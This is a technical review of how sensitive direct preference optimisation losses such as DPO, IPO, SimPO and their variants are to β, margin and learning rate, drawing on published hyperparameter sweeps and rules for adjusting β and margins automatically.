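All these theorems are statistical guarantees. They bound the harm from limited data, assuming that training has found the minimiser of the loss or a policy close to it. They do not bound the number of steps an algorithm needs to get there, as an optimisation guarantee would. The theorems of Viano and colleagues apply only to the exact minimiser over a restricted class. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues covers any policy within ε of the minimum, but it does not predict how small an ε Adam will reach.

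Smoothness matters mainly for optimisation, where an upper limit on curvature determines which step sizes are safe. A lower limit on curvature helps with the performance guarantees and also speeds up gradient descent near the minimum. For a language model, neither limit carries over from curvature with respect to the gap to curvature with respect to the weights, as the toy network with one weight showed.

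Training can reach the exact minimiser in at least one case. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) considers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from the normalising constant. For these policies, IPO becomes ordinary linear regression and a single formula gives the best weights, but a full language model has no such formula.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how a decrease in its loss increases the expected reward. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues partly provides one, but it applies only to policies already near the minimum and relies on assumptions about coverage and the policy class. It does not cover early training, when the loss can fall while the chosen responses become less likely.

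With one label per pair, the DPO loss of a fully flexible policy has no finite minimiser. The range restriction in these theorems creates one by placing each pair's implicit reward gap at the edge of the allowed range. Ordinary DPO training imposes no such limit and relies on early stopping, so the deployed policy is usually not the one the theorems describe.

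## How sensitive results are to β, margin and learning rate

The performance guarantees assume that training gets close to the minimiser, and they give no usable value for β or the learning rate, so practitioners find these values with sweeps. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 report relevant sweeps. None of them trains a hinge loss, so they show how sensitive smooth losses are, but not whether a kink in the loss increases that sensitivity.

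### Logistic and squared losses under equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest sweep, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuning eight losses in six settings. One setting was summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B; three used general instructions from UltraFeedback, with Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B; and two used mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. For most losses, they crossed at least six values of β with three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

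Comparing DPO with IPO best isolates the effect of loss shape, because within each setting both methods used the same starting model, reference model and data, and neither divided log-probabilities by response length. The table shows each method's score at its best hyperparameters.

| Setting | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
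| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 28.2 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 32.8 | 32.3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The summary scores are win rates against reference summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. The UltraFeedback scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for response length, and the mathematics scores are average accuracies over six test sets. Neither loss is consistently better. The largest difference is 1.4 points, on Llama 3.1 8B, where the standard error of a score is about 0.8.

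The best values of β differ far more than the scores do, and the curvature of the losses roughly predicts these differences. According to the expansion around Δ = 0, IPO needs about a quarter of DPO's β for the same regularisation. IPO's best β is within a factor of 2.5 of that prediction in all five rows, and also on Mistral 7B (0.005 for DPO, 0.001 for IPO). Adjacent β values in the grids differ by up to a factor of five, so any closer agreement would be due to chance.

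IPO's squared loss did not usually need a lower learning rate than DPO's logistic loss. Its best rate was the same in three settings, higher in two and lower in one. Viano and colleagues, by contrast, lowered IPO's rate tenfold. Gradient clipping may have made the higher rates workable. IPO's slope on a new pair is −1,000 at β = 0.001, compared with −0.0015 for DPO at β = 0.003. On Llama 3.1 8B, IPO's gradients therefore almost certainly exceeded Gorbatovski and colleagues' cap of 2 on gradient length. Clipping shortens such gradients to the same length, so the comparison is between a logistic loss and a squared loss in which most batches had equal weight.

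The learning-rate grid was usually too narrow to locate the optimum. Across all eight losses and six settings, a loss ran at more than one rate in 47 cases. In 36 of them, the best rate was the lowest or highest in the grid, so a rate outside it might have done better.

Viano and colleagues, who found that RDPO outperformed DPO, ran their DPO baseline at β = 0.1. For one of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same dataset and at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the sweep found a best β of 0.003 from a grid that included 0.1. The two studies started from different checkpoints, so the values may not transfer exactly. Still, β = 0.1 probably kept the DPO baseline too close to its reference model, and RDPO's looser constraint could account for part of its lead.

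### What tuning leaves of the differences between methods

A default β can be misleading, as two of the eight losses show. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) replace the log-ratio to a reference model with the log-odds of a response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the response's length-normalised probability. Neither loss originally had a β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it on summaries, ORPO's win rate rose by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, which reduced the gap between them from about 39 points to 3.

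After tuning, seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6% on summaries, and ASFT scored 87.2%. On UltraFeedback with the 3B model, all eight were within about a point of each other. A clear difference appeared only with larger models, and it depended on a property of the methods other than smoothness.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ASFT, Cal-DPO, NCA and APO-Zero (a variant of anchored preference optimisation) are pointwise losses, which have a separate term for each response. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 26.8 and 28.3 and the pointwise methods between 20.8 and 23.2. The pairwise average was 5.1 points higher. If the eight scores were randomly shuffled between the two groups, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that every pairwise method outscored every pointwise one.

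The number of runs does not explain the gap. More runs give a method more chances of a lucky high score, but on this model NCA had a grid of 36 settings, while DPO had 18 and SimPO only seven. A single lucky setting doesn't explain it either, because the average of each pairwise method's three best settings also beat that of every pointwise method. The difference between a method's best score and its top-three average is a rough measure of tunability. On the 8B model, this difference was 0.7 points for DPO, 1.1 for IPO and 2.6 for ORPO. On the 3B model it was 0.3 for DPO and 0.1 for IPO, so neither the logistic nor the squared loss was reliably easier to tune.

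Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence from the reference model, using the best learning rate at each β. This checks whether a method scores higher only because it has moved further from the reference model. With the 8B model, the pairwise methods reached higher scores than the others, though the confidence intervals overlap along the curves. On summaries and with the 3B model, the two groups were indistinguishable. At high β, the KL divergence of ORPO and ASFT does not return to zero as it does for the other methods, because their losses do not include the reference model.

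The result weakens the case for remedies that anchor each response separately. In the experiments that introduced Cal-DPO, it beat DPO by 13.1 points on GSM8K. When both methods were tuned on Qwen2.5 7B, DPO scored 83.0% and Cal-DPO 82.7%. The later comparison used a different model and data, so it is not a replication, but it shows that the original lead does not carry over to every well-tuned comparison.

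The proposed explanation is that anchoring uses up model capacity. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, whereas a pointwise loss also pushes the average score for each prompt towards a particular level. In a toy experiment with 1,000 random seeds, all the losses ranked responses equally well when the average score was the same for every prompt. When half the prompts had higher averages, pointwise losses did worse in a network with three hidden units but matched the pairwise losses in networks with more than four hidden units. The toy result fits the pattern across language models, although nobody has measured spare capacity in a language model directly.

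### SimPO and length-normalised DPO

SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, has two settings of its own. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

This loss weights each pair by a logistic curve, as DPO does, but the curve depends on the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses, with no reference model. The margin γ shifts the curve to the right, so a pair keeps more than half its maximum weight until the chosen response's average exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that difference is 0.5 per token, or 50 in total log-probability for two responses of 100 tokens each.

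Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, compared SimPO and DPO with a method halfway between them. Length-normalised DPO, or LN-DPO, keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the response's length. With $u$ for the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model and $v$ for the rejected one's, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{u}{|y_w|}-\frac{v}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big).$$

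Moving the reference terms to one side turns this loss into SimPO with a different margin for each pair, equal to β times the reference model's per-token preference. If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the trained model must rank it correctly by a wider one. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this reduces sensitivity to wrong labels, because the required margin is smaller when the reference model scores the two responses similarly.

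Dividing by length also makes one value of β suit pairs of different lengths. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.05 per token and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, Δ is 10 for responses of 100 tokens and 100 for responses of 1,000 tokens. Under DPO at β = 0.1, the shorter pair keeps 54% of its initial weight and the longer one keeps less than 0.01%. Under LN-DPO, both pairs keep the same share.

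The experiments used Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, with training data from SafeRLHF and test prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets cover helpfulness and safety. A reward model judged the answers, and the three methods performed similarly at their best settings.

| Best setting of each method | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the starting model (%) | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
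| Win rate over the dataset's chosen response (%) | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Average length (tokens) | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55 | 41 | 44 |

The methods differed more when they were not at their best settings. DPO's answers beat SimPO's in 47.5% of direct comparisons between the best runs, and in 44.3% between the runs at each method's 75th percentile. Over the whole grid, LN-DPO and SimPO had higher average scores than DPO. Lower values of β gave DPO better results but more variation between runs, and Ahrabian and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a compromise.

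### Why DPO varied more at low β

The likely reason is that β sets how far Δ can grow before the logistic slope becomes small. At a high β, runs with different learning rates and numbers of epochs all end near the starting model, so their scores are similar. Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to improve on that model. At a low β, how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so these settings can make a run much better or much worse.

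β and the learning rate may have to be tuned together. Raising the rate and lowering β both let the model move further, so one can partly substitute for the other. Results from Gorbatovski and colleagues offer some support for this. They plotted each run's score against the learning rate divided by β, and each method's curve had much the same shape at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

LN-DPO and SimPO are more stable than DPO partly because their grids covered narrower ranges of β. DPO's β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a fiftyfold range, while LN-DPO's ran from 1 to 3.5 and SimPO's from 1 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.6. The β values are also on different scales, because LN-DPO and SimPO normalise by response length. For responses of 120 tokens, about the average length of DPO's outputs, LN-DPO's range is equivalent to 0.008 to 0.029 for DPO. Only the lowest of DPO's five values, 0.01, falls within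 that range, and the highest is 17 times its upper limit.

Ahrabian and colleagues say they extended each range until performance levelled off or became extremely variable, so they chose the DPO grid with some care. Even so, a method tested over a 3.5-fold range will usually show less spread than one tested over a fiftyfold range. A fair test would use the same range of β for all three methods, after converting for length.

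The study also does not isolate the effect of the loss's shape, because all three losses are logistic and smooth. LN-DPO differs from DPO only in length normalisation, and SimPO differs from LN-DPO in both the margin and the reference model. Any real differences in stability must come from those choices. The study uses one model and one pair of datasets, and its results do not separate variation between seeds from variation between settings.

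### How the best setting changes with the task

Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point because β and γ made little difference to its results. Some later papers describe these values as hard to choose and set β or γ automatically. Both can be true, because a wide range of values may work well on one dataset but not on another.

Mathematics provides examples of both. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four small sets of 1,097 to 1,586 preference pairs each. In every pair, the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one was wrong. The sets differed in how a model had generated the solutions. The simplest method was ordinary sampling. The most successful, Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS), had the model list five approaches to a problem and then write a solution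 for each.

For DPO they tried eight combinations of learning rate and β. On the DTS data, the learning rate mattered more than β.

| DPO on DTS data, GSM8K accuracy (%) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 80.5 | – | – |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 81.2 | – | – |
| Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 79.2 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.5 | 77.7 | 77.3 |

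The untrained model scored 76.1%. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.1 points, so the learning rate probably affects the scores in the β = 0.01 column, but the differences between β values at the same learning rate are within noise. At the lowest learning rate, β has almost no effect because the model barely changes. On the other three datasets, all eight combinations scored within two points of each other.

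Dokmeci and colleagues conclude that 0.01 was consistently the best β for DPO. But on MATH-500, a harder test with 500 problems, the best score on the chain-of-thought data came at 0.05. The standard error is over two points, larger than most of the differences in score, so the best β cannot be identified from this test. The learning rate clearly mattered for ORPO. The rate in the original ORPO paper, 8 × 10⁻⁶, badly damaged the model, and rates between 7 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best results.

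On the DTS data, SimPO's best GSM8K score over five training epochs varied little with its hyperparameters, from 82.5% to 83.2% across six combinations of β, γ and learning rate. Its scores varied much more between epochs on the chain-of-thought data, where the best epoch scored 77.6% and the other four averaged about 47%, far below the untrained model. SimPO's average over all five epochs was 53.0% on that data and 59.7% on solutions from a tree search, while DPO's average never fell below 74% on GSM8K.

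A sweep that reports only the best epoch hides a third setting, the length of training. SimPO's lack of a reference model is a plausible cause of its collapses, because nothing in its loss penalises distance from the starting model. The data must also contribute, since the same loss was stable on the DTS pairs. Dokmeci and colleagues point to repetitive, low-quality rejected solutions in the chain-of-thought data.

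SimPO's best settings also varied widely between studies.

| Study and task | Model | Best β | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues, helpfulness and safety | Phi-3 Medium | 1.0–1.5 | about 0.8–1.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 0.8 |
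| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B | 20 | 0.05 |
| Dokmeci and colleagues, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10 | 0.03 |

The last ratio may be a difference in notation. Dokmeci and colleagues give γ as 0.3, but the SimPO paper recommends choosing the ratio γ/β, and 0.3 would be a more usual value for that ratio than for γ. Entering the number in the wrong field would make the training margin ten times too large or too small.

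Even without that row, the best β ranges from 1 to 20. A grid suited to chat data would miss the values that worked for mathematics. DPO's best β also rose, from 0.003–0.01 on UltraFeedback to 0.05–0.1 on the Qwen2.5 mathematics tasks. In four of the six settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, SimPO's best β was 200 to 400 times DPO's. That ratio is a plausible response length in tokens, so both increases may reflect the same change in how much regularisation the task needed.

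### When the settings hardly matter

At the other extreme, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used 283,011 labelled examples, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They varied the learning rate at β = 0.2, then tried β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the best rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶.

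Accuracy on 40,430 held-out examples stayed between about 89.6% and 89.8% across the sweep. The standard error is 0.15 points, so the sweep showed no reliable effect of learning rate or β. A later run with the same learning rate and β as one run in the sweep reached 90.05%, perhaps because it trained for longer. These two runs differ by more than the whole range of the sweep.

The task itself explains much of this. The loss that Feng and Yang write down has no reference model. With only two possible labels, the difference between their log-probabilities is the log-odds of the correct one, and at β = 1 the loss becomes

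$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. That is exactly the loss of ordinary supervised training. The model had already had nine epochs of such training on the same examples and had little left to learn. The result is a useful warning against generalising from easy tasks, but it says little about how DPO behaves on long responses.

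### Optimisation success as a predictor

All these sweeps vary the loss and the settings and then measure the outcome. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, also asked how well the optimiser had done its job. They argue that win rate is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone, and they study objectives that target it directly:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

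Here $y$ is a response from the trained model, $y_0$ is one from a fixed opponent, and $h$ is an increasing function. This has the same form as ΨPO, the general objective in the IPO paper, with $h$ in place of Ψ. Increasing the first term means increasing the win rate, as rescaled by $h$. DPO lacks this property, because its loss can fall on the training pairs while the model shifts probability to bad responses outside them.

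In theory, the direct objectives should therefore do better. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two dialogue datasets. They trained a judge model and used it both to relabel all the preferences and to measure win rates. They combined three choices of $h$ (the probability itself, its logarithm and its log-odds), four values of β from 0.001 to 1, and three sources of preference probabilities, one of which was the judge itself. They trained the models with PPO.

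The direct objectives performed well below their ideal solutions. Of the 72 combinations over both datasets, 19 ended with a win rate below 50% against the starting model. No choice of $h$ was consistently best. Using the judge's own probabilities, which removes all error in the reward, did not reliably improve results. On one dataset, with the log-odds objective at β = 0.001, the win rate was 70.5% with a learned reward model and 42.0% with the judge. DPO matched its predicted win rate when regularisation was strong but fell below it when regularisation was weak.

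Training loss, the measure of optimisation success, predicted the win rate on test prompts better than any design choice did. A Spearman test, which compares the rank order of the runs, gave p = 0.00008 for training loss, 0.13 for β and 0.97 for the source of the probabilities. If the test covered all 72 combinations, the p-value for training loss corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 in magnitude, which is moderate and leaves most of the variation in rank unexplained.

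Some of the correlation is expected, since the training loss contains a version of the win rate. Pooling the losses is also crude, because they are on different scales for different $h$ and β. The weakness of the other predictors is more informative. Changing β a thousandfold greatly changes the ideal solution, yet it had no clear overall effect on the result. This supports the idea that the difficulty of optimisation can matter more than the choice of objective. It does not show that non-smoothness causes the difficulty, because PPO differs from offline training in many other ways, including the noise from sampling new responses.

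### The comparison that is missing

None of the sweeps discussed here compares a smooth and a kinked version of one loss with everything else fixed. The closest is Tang and colleagues' comparison of the hinge and the truncated quadratic, in which both reached similar peak performance. But those losses also weight pairs differently below the margin, and the experiment varied β without testing it in combination with different learning rates.

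A direct test would round off the hinge's corner. With $z=\beta\Delta$ and a small width $s$, one can use

$$f_s(z)=\begin{cases}1-z-\frac{s}{2}, & z\le 1-s\\[2pt] \frac{(1-z)^2}{2s}, & 1-s<z<1\\[2pt] 0, & z\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The slope is −1 before the corner and 0 after it, as in the hinge, but changes steadily across the corner. The largest curvature is $1/s$, so the loss is smooth for any positive $s$ and approaches the ordinary hinge as $s$ shrinks. Researchers could run the same grid of β and learning rates, with several seeds, for $s$ = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. The region of good settings should narrow as $s$ falls if non-smoothness makes a loss hard to tune, but stay about as wide if the cause is the flat region or the scale of β.

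## Choosing hyperparameters in practice

The test of the rounded hinge would take 192 training runs with four values of β, four learning rates and three seeds. The published searches described here use 15 to 20 runs per method, so the choice of runs matters.

### The cost of a search

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) search for hyperparameters in two stages in *Pre-DPO*. For DPO, they first fix the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and train with seven values of β between 0.005 and 1. They then try the two best values of β with each of four other learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. For SimPO, the first stage covers two values of β and six of γ.

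| Runs needed | First stage | Second stage | Total | Full grid, four rates | Full grid, all five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 15 | 28 | 35 |
| SimPO | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 20 | 48 | 60 |

The saving depends on the best β staying roughly the same when the learning rate changes. It may shift, because a higher rate and a lower β both let the model move further. Suppose the best β rises in proportion to the learning rate. Moving from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to any of the other four rates then changes the best β by at most a factor of two. Neighbouring β values in the grid differ by factors of 2 to 5, so carrying two of them forward gives reasonable protection against such a shift. A tenfold change in the learning rate would change the best β tenfold, say from 0.05 to 0.005, and the second stage would probably miss it.

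The range of the grid matters too. DPO's best β was 0.005, the lowest value tried, for two of the four models, so an even lower value might have done better. SimPO's best β was the higher of the two values tried for all four models.

*AdaDPO* (2026) instead uses a full grid of four learning rates and four values of β for both DPO and its own variant. This takes 16 runs per method, one more than the staged search for DPO. It tests every combination, but over a twentyfold range of β instead of a 200-fold one. The paper reports the best result, along with statistics over the whole grid that show how much each method depends on its settings. A grid like this suits a familiar loss and dataset, where earlier work narrows the range of β, but a wide first scan is safer for an unfamiliar loss.

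Pre-DPO needs two hyperparameter searches, one for each round of training. It trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then goes back to the starting model and runs DPO with the trained model as the reference. With DPO in both rounds, the best β was between 0.005 and 0.05 in the first round and between 0.05 and 0.2 in the second. A higher β makes sense in the second round because it holds the model near one that has already improved. Pre-DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 points on average. On two Llama 3.2 3B models it added 2.0 and 3.0 points, while a second epoch of ordinary DPO changed the score by +0.5 and −1.1, so longer training does not explain the gain.

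### Default values

The usual default for DPO is β = 0.1. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) call this value typical in *β-DPO*, and Viano and colleagues call it standard, together with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The sweeps suggest that 0.1 is often too high for β. Pan and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO on ten combinations of model and data in total, and the best β was below 0.1 in nine of them.

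A default value also suits only the formula it was chosen for. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses β = 0.05 when log-ratios are summed over a whole response and β = 18.2 when they are averaged per token. The larger value is 0.05 multiplied by 364.5, the median response length in the paper's data. Anyone who copies β from a software library or a published recipe should therefore check whether the loss divides by response length. They should also copy the learning rate and number of epochs.

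### Adjusting β during training

Several methods try to replace part of the search with a rule. One of them, β-DPO, grew out of an experiment with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on two versions of a dialogue dataset. In the original version, the two responses in each pair were close in quality. For the other, Wu and colleagues replaced the rejected response with output from a small fine-tuned model, which made the two responses easy to tell apart. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on the close pairs but raised it from 7% to 31% on the easy pairs, according to figures reproduced in *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues attribute the low win rate on easy pairs at β = 0.1 to overfitting. A model separates easy pairs quickly, and at a low β the loss keeps widening gaps that are already large.

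Their rule sets β separately for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\big].$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit reward gap, computed with the starting value $\beta_0$, and $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and α = 0.5, a batch whose average is 1 above the running average gets β = 0.15, and one that is 1 below gets 0.05. A filter also favours pairs with gaps near the running average, since extreme gaps suggest wrong labels or pairs from which the model can learn little more. Wu and colleagues considered setting β for each pair but warn that this can destabilise training.

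Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models of three sizes. When Khorasani and colleagues reran the method on Llama models, it won only 24.5% of comparisons with DPO at 1 billion parameters and 8.7% at 8 billion. This may be because their printed formula uses the log-ratio gap Δ where Wu and colleagues use $\beta_0\Delta$. At $\beta_0=0.05$, that makes the rule 20 times as sensitive to the gap, so the α of 0.2 that Khorasani and colleagues used acts like an α of 4, although Wu and colleagues limit α to 1. A batch whose average Δ is just 5 below the running average would get a β of zero without the formula's minimum of 0.001. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original method, but it shows how much results can depend on the units of a new hyperparameter.

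Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that the batch rule depends on how many pairs the hardware processes at once. Their method, ε-DPO, chooses β for each pair by estimating what training with a slightly different β would have produced. The estimate uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives each possible next token. With $f_\theta$ for the trained model's logits and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, the two estimates are

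$$(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta-\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}\;\;\text{for }\frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad (1-\varepsilon)f_\theta+\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}\;\;\text{for }\frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For each preference pair, the rule compares two small adjustments to the model, one away from the reference model and one back towards it. If moving away favours the chosen response more strongly and moving back favours it less, the pair gets a lower β. If both effects are reversed, it gets a higher β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. DPO already computes the logits from both models, so the rule needs no extra passes through either network.

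With ε = 0.01, β can change by about 1% per step. If the rule lowered it for every pair over 100 steps, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.037. The initial β therefore matters less in a long training run, and ε determines how quickly its influence fades. The estimates assume that the current model is the best one for the current β, which is doubtful early in training. Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO outperforms β-DPO and most other variants of DPO on chat benchmarks.

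### Why SimPO's settings interact

Fan and colleagues start from SimPO, which has no reference model. Let $d$ be the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The size of the slope in $d$ is

$$\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta d-\gamma)\big].$$

| Size of slope, γ = 0 | $d=-0.5$ | $d=0$ | $d=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 4.62 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| β = 10 | 9.93 | 5.00 | 0.07 |

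Doubling SimPO's β roughly doubles the gradient on a badly ordered pair and cuts the gradient on a well-ordered one by more than 80%. β has both effects in DPO too, but all DPO pairs start at a gap of zero. SimPO pairs start at different values of $d$, so from the first step β affects which pairs contribute most to the gradient.

The slope also depends on the margin γ. With γ = 3, the slope at $d=0.5$ is 3.1 for β = 5 and 1.2 for β = 10. Changing β while γ is fixed also changes the required difference per token, γ/β, which is 0.6 for β = 5 and 0.3 for β = 10. Searching over β and the ratio γ/β removes this part of the interaction between β and γ.

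To show that γ is sensitive to the data, Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with γ at 6, 3 and 1. As γ fell, the win rate on close pairs rose from 3.2% to 46.9% and then 49.5%, while on easy pairs it stayed between 30% and 32%. However, they used β = 2 for the close pairs and β = 10 for the easy ones, so the margin per token (γ/β) ranged from 3 to 0.5 for close pairs and from 0.6 to 0.1 for easy ones. A margin of 3 requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 20 times as probable, on average, as the rejected one's. The collapse on close pairs at γ = 6 may come from that extreme margin rather than from the type of data.

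### Setting the margin from a quantile

Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, divides the difference by the size of the sum. With $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\Big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-g)\Big)^2,\qquad g=\frac{\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l}{|\bar\ell_w+\bar\ell_l|}.$$

If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, then $g=0.4/2=0.2$. The value of $g$ always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both averages by β would leave $g$ unchanged, so the method has no β. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so a pair with $g$ above ξ has almost no influence.

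Squaring LeakyReLU removes its kink at zero, because the slope then approaches zero from both sides. As a function of $g$, the loss is nearly the truncated quadratic that Tang and colleagues tested. Fan and colleagues compared three versions on a Llama 3 8B model. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 57.5% with LeakyReLU, 57.2% with an exactly flat region and 21.7% with an ordinary squared loss, which pulls back every pair that overshoots ξ. Only the two versions with a flat or nearly flat region improved on the untrained model, which scored 24.0%.

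To choose ξ, they compute $g$ for every pair with the starting model and take a high quantile. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model built the dataset, reasoning that such a model can rank responses of similar quality, and the 99.9th percentile if the reward model was weaker.

| Model trained | Reward model | 95th percentile of $g$ | 99th percentile of $g$ | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
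| Mistral 7B | weaker | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | weaker | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, v0.2 data | stronger | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | stronger | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The two Llama datasets have almost the same percentiles, yet the rule gives them very different values of ξ. The distribution alone therefore does not determine ξ, and the user must also judge the reward model. A wrong judgement can greatly reduce the win rate. On the v0.2 data, using the 99.9th percentile lowered it from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Small changes did little harm, since every percentile tried from the 90th to the 95th gave a win rate of at least 56.4%.

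Across the four models, ξ-DPO beat tuned SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points. On a test of writing database queries, which can be checked by running them, ξ-DPO scored 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%, although SimPO used its original settings. The main benefit is thus a shorter search, since Fan and colleagues list 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and two quantiles for ξ-DPO.

*SimPER* (2025) has neither a β nor a margin. It scores each response by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the response's tokens are, on average, under the model. Its average rank among the methods compared over ten benchmarks was between 1.3 and 2.0 on four models, while DPO's was 4.7 on Mistral-7B. The paper describes its baselines as thoroughly tuned, but the GSM8K scores of DPO, IPO and SLiC on Mistral-7B match those in the Cal-DPO tests to one decimal place, so they may come from the same runs.

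When Fan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SimPER, the model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3%, compared with 20.3% for DPO, 30.2% for SimPO and 33.2% for ξ-DPO. Training with a loss that has no hyperparameters, such as SimPER, still requires choosing a learning rate and a stopping point. Fan and colleagues reused the learning rate from their other runs, and a different one might have suited SimPER better.

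### Margins for each pair or prompt

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, keep SimPO's β and set γ for each pair. They use pointwise mutual information, $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y)$, which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of a response. A stock phrase is probable after almost any prompt, and subtracting $\log\pi(y)$ removes that advantage. With $I$ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, the margin is

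$$\gamma=\gamma_{\min}+(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,I)}.$$

A pair that the model orders wrongly by this measure gets the largest margin, and the margin shrinks as the order becomes clearer. As written, $I$ is a sum over whole responses, where differences of 10 or more are common. Since $e^{-10}$ is about 0.00005, most pairs would then get a margin very close to one of the two limits, and the user still has to choose those limits.

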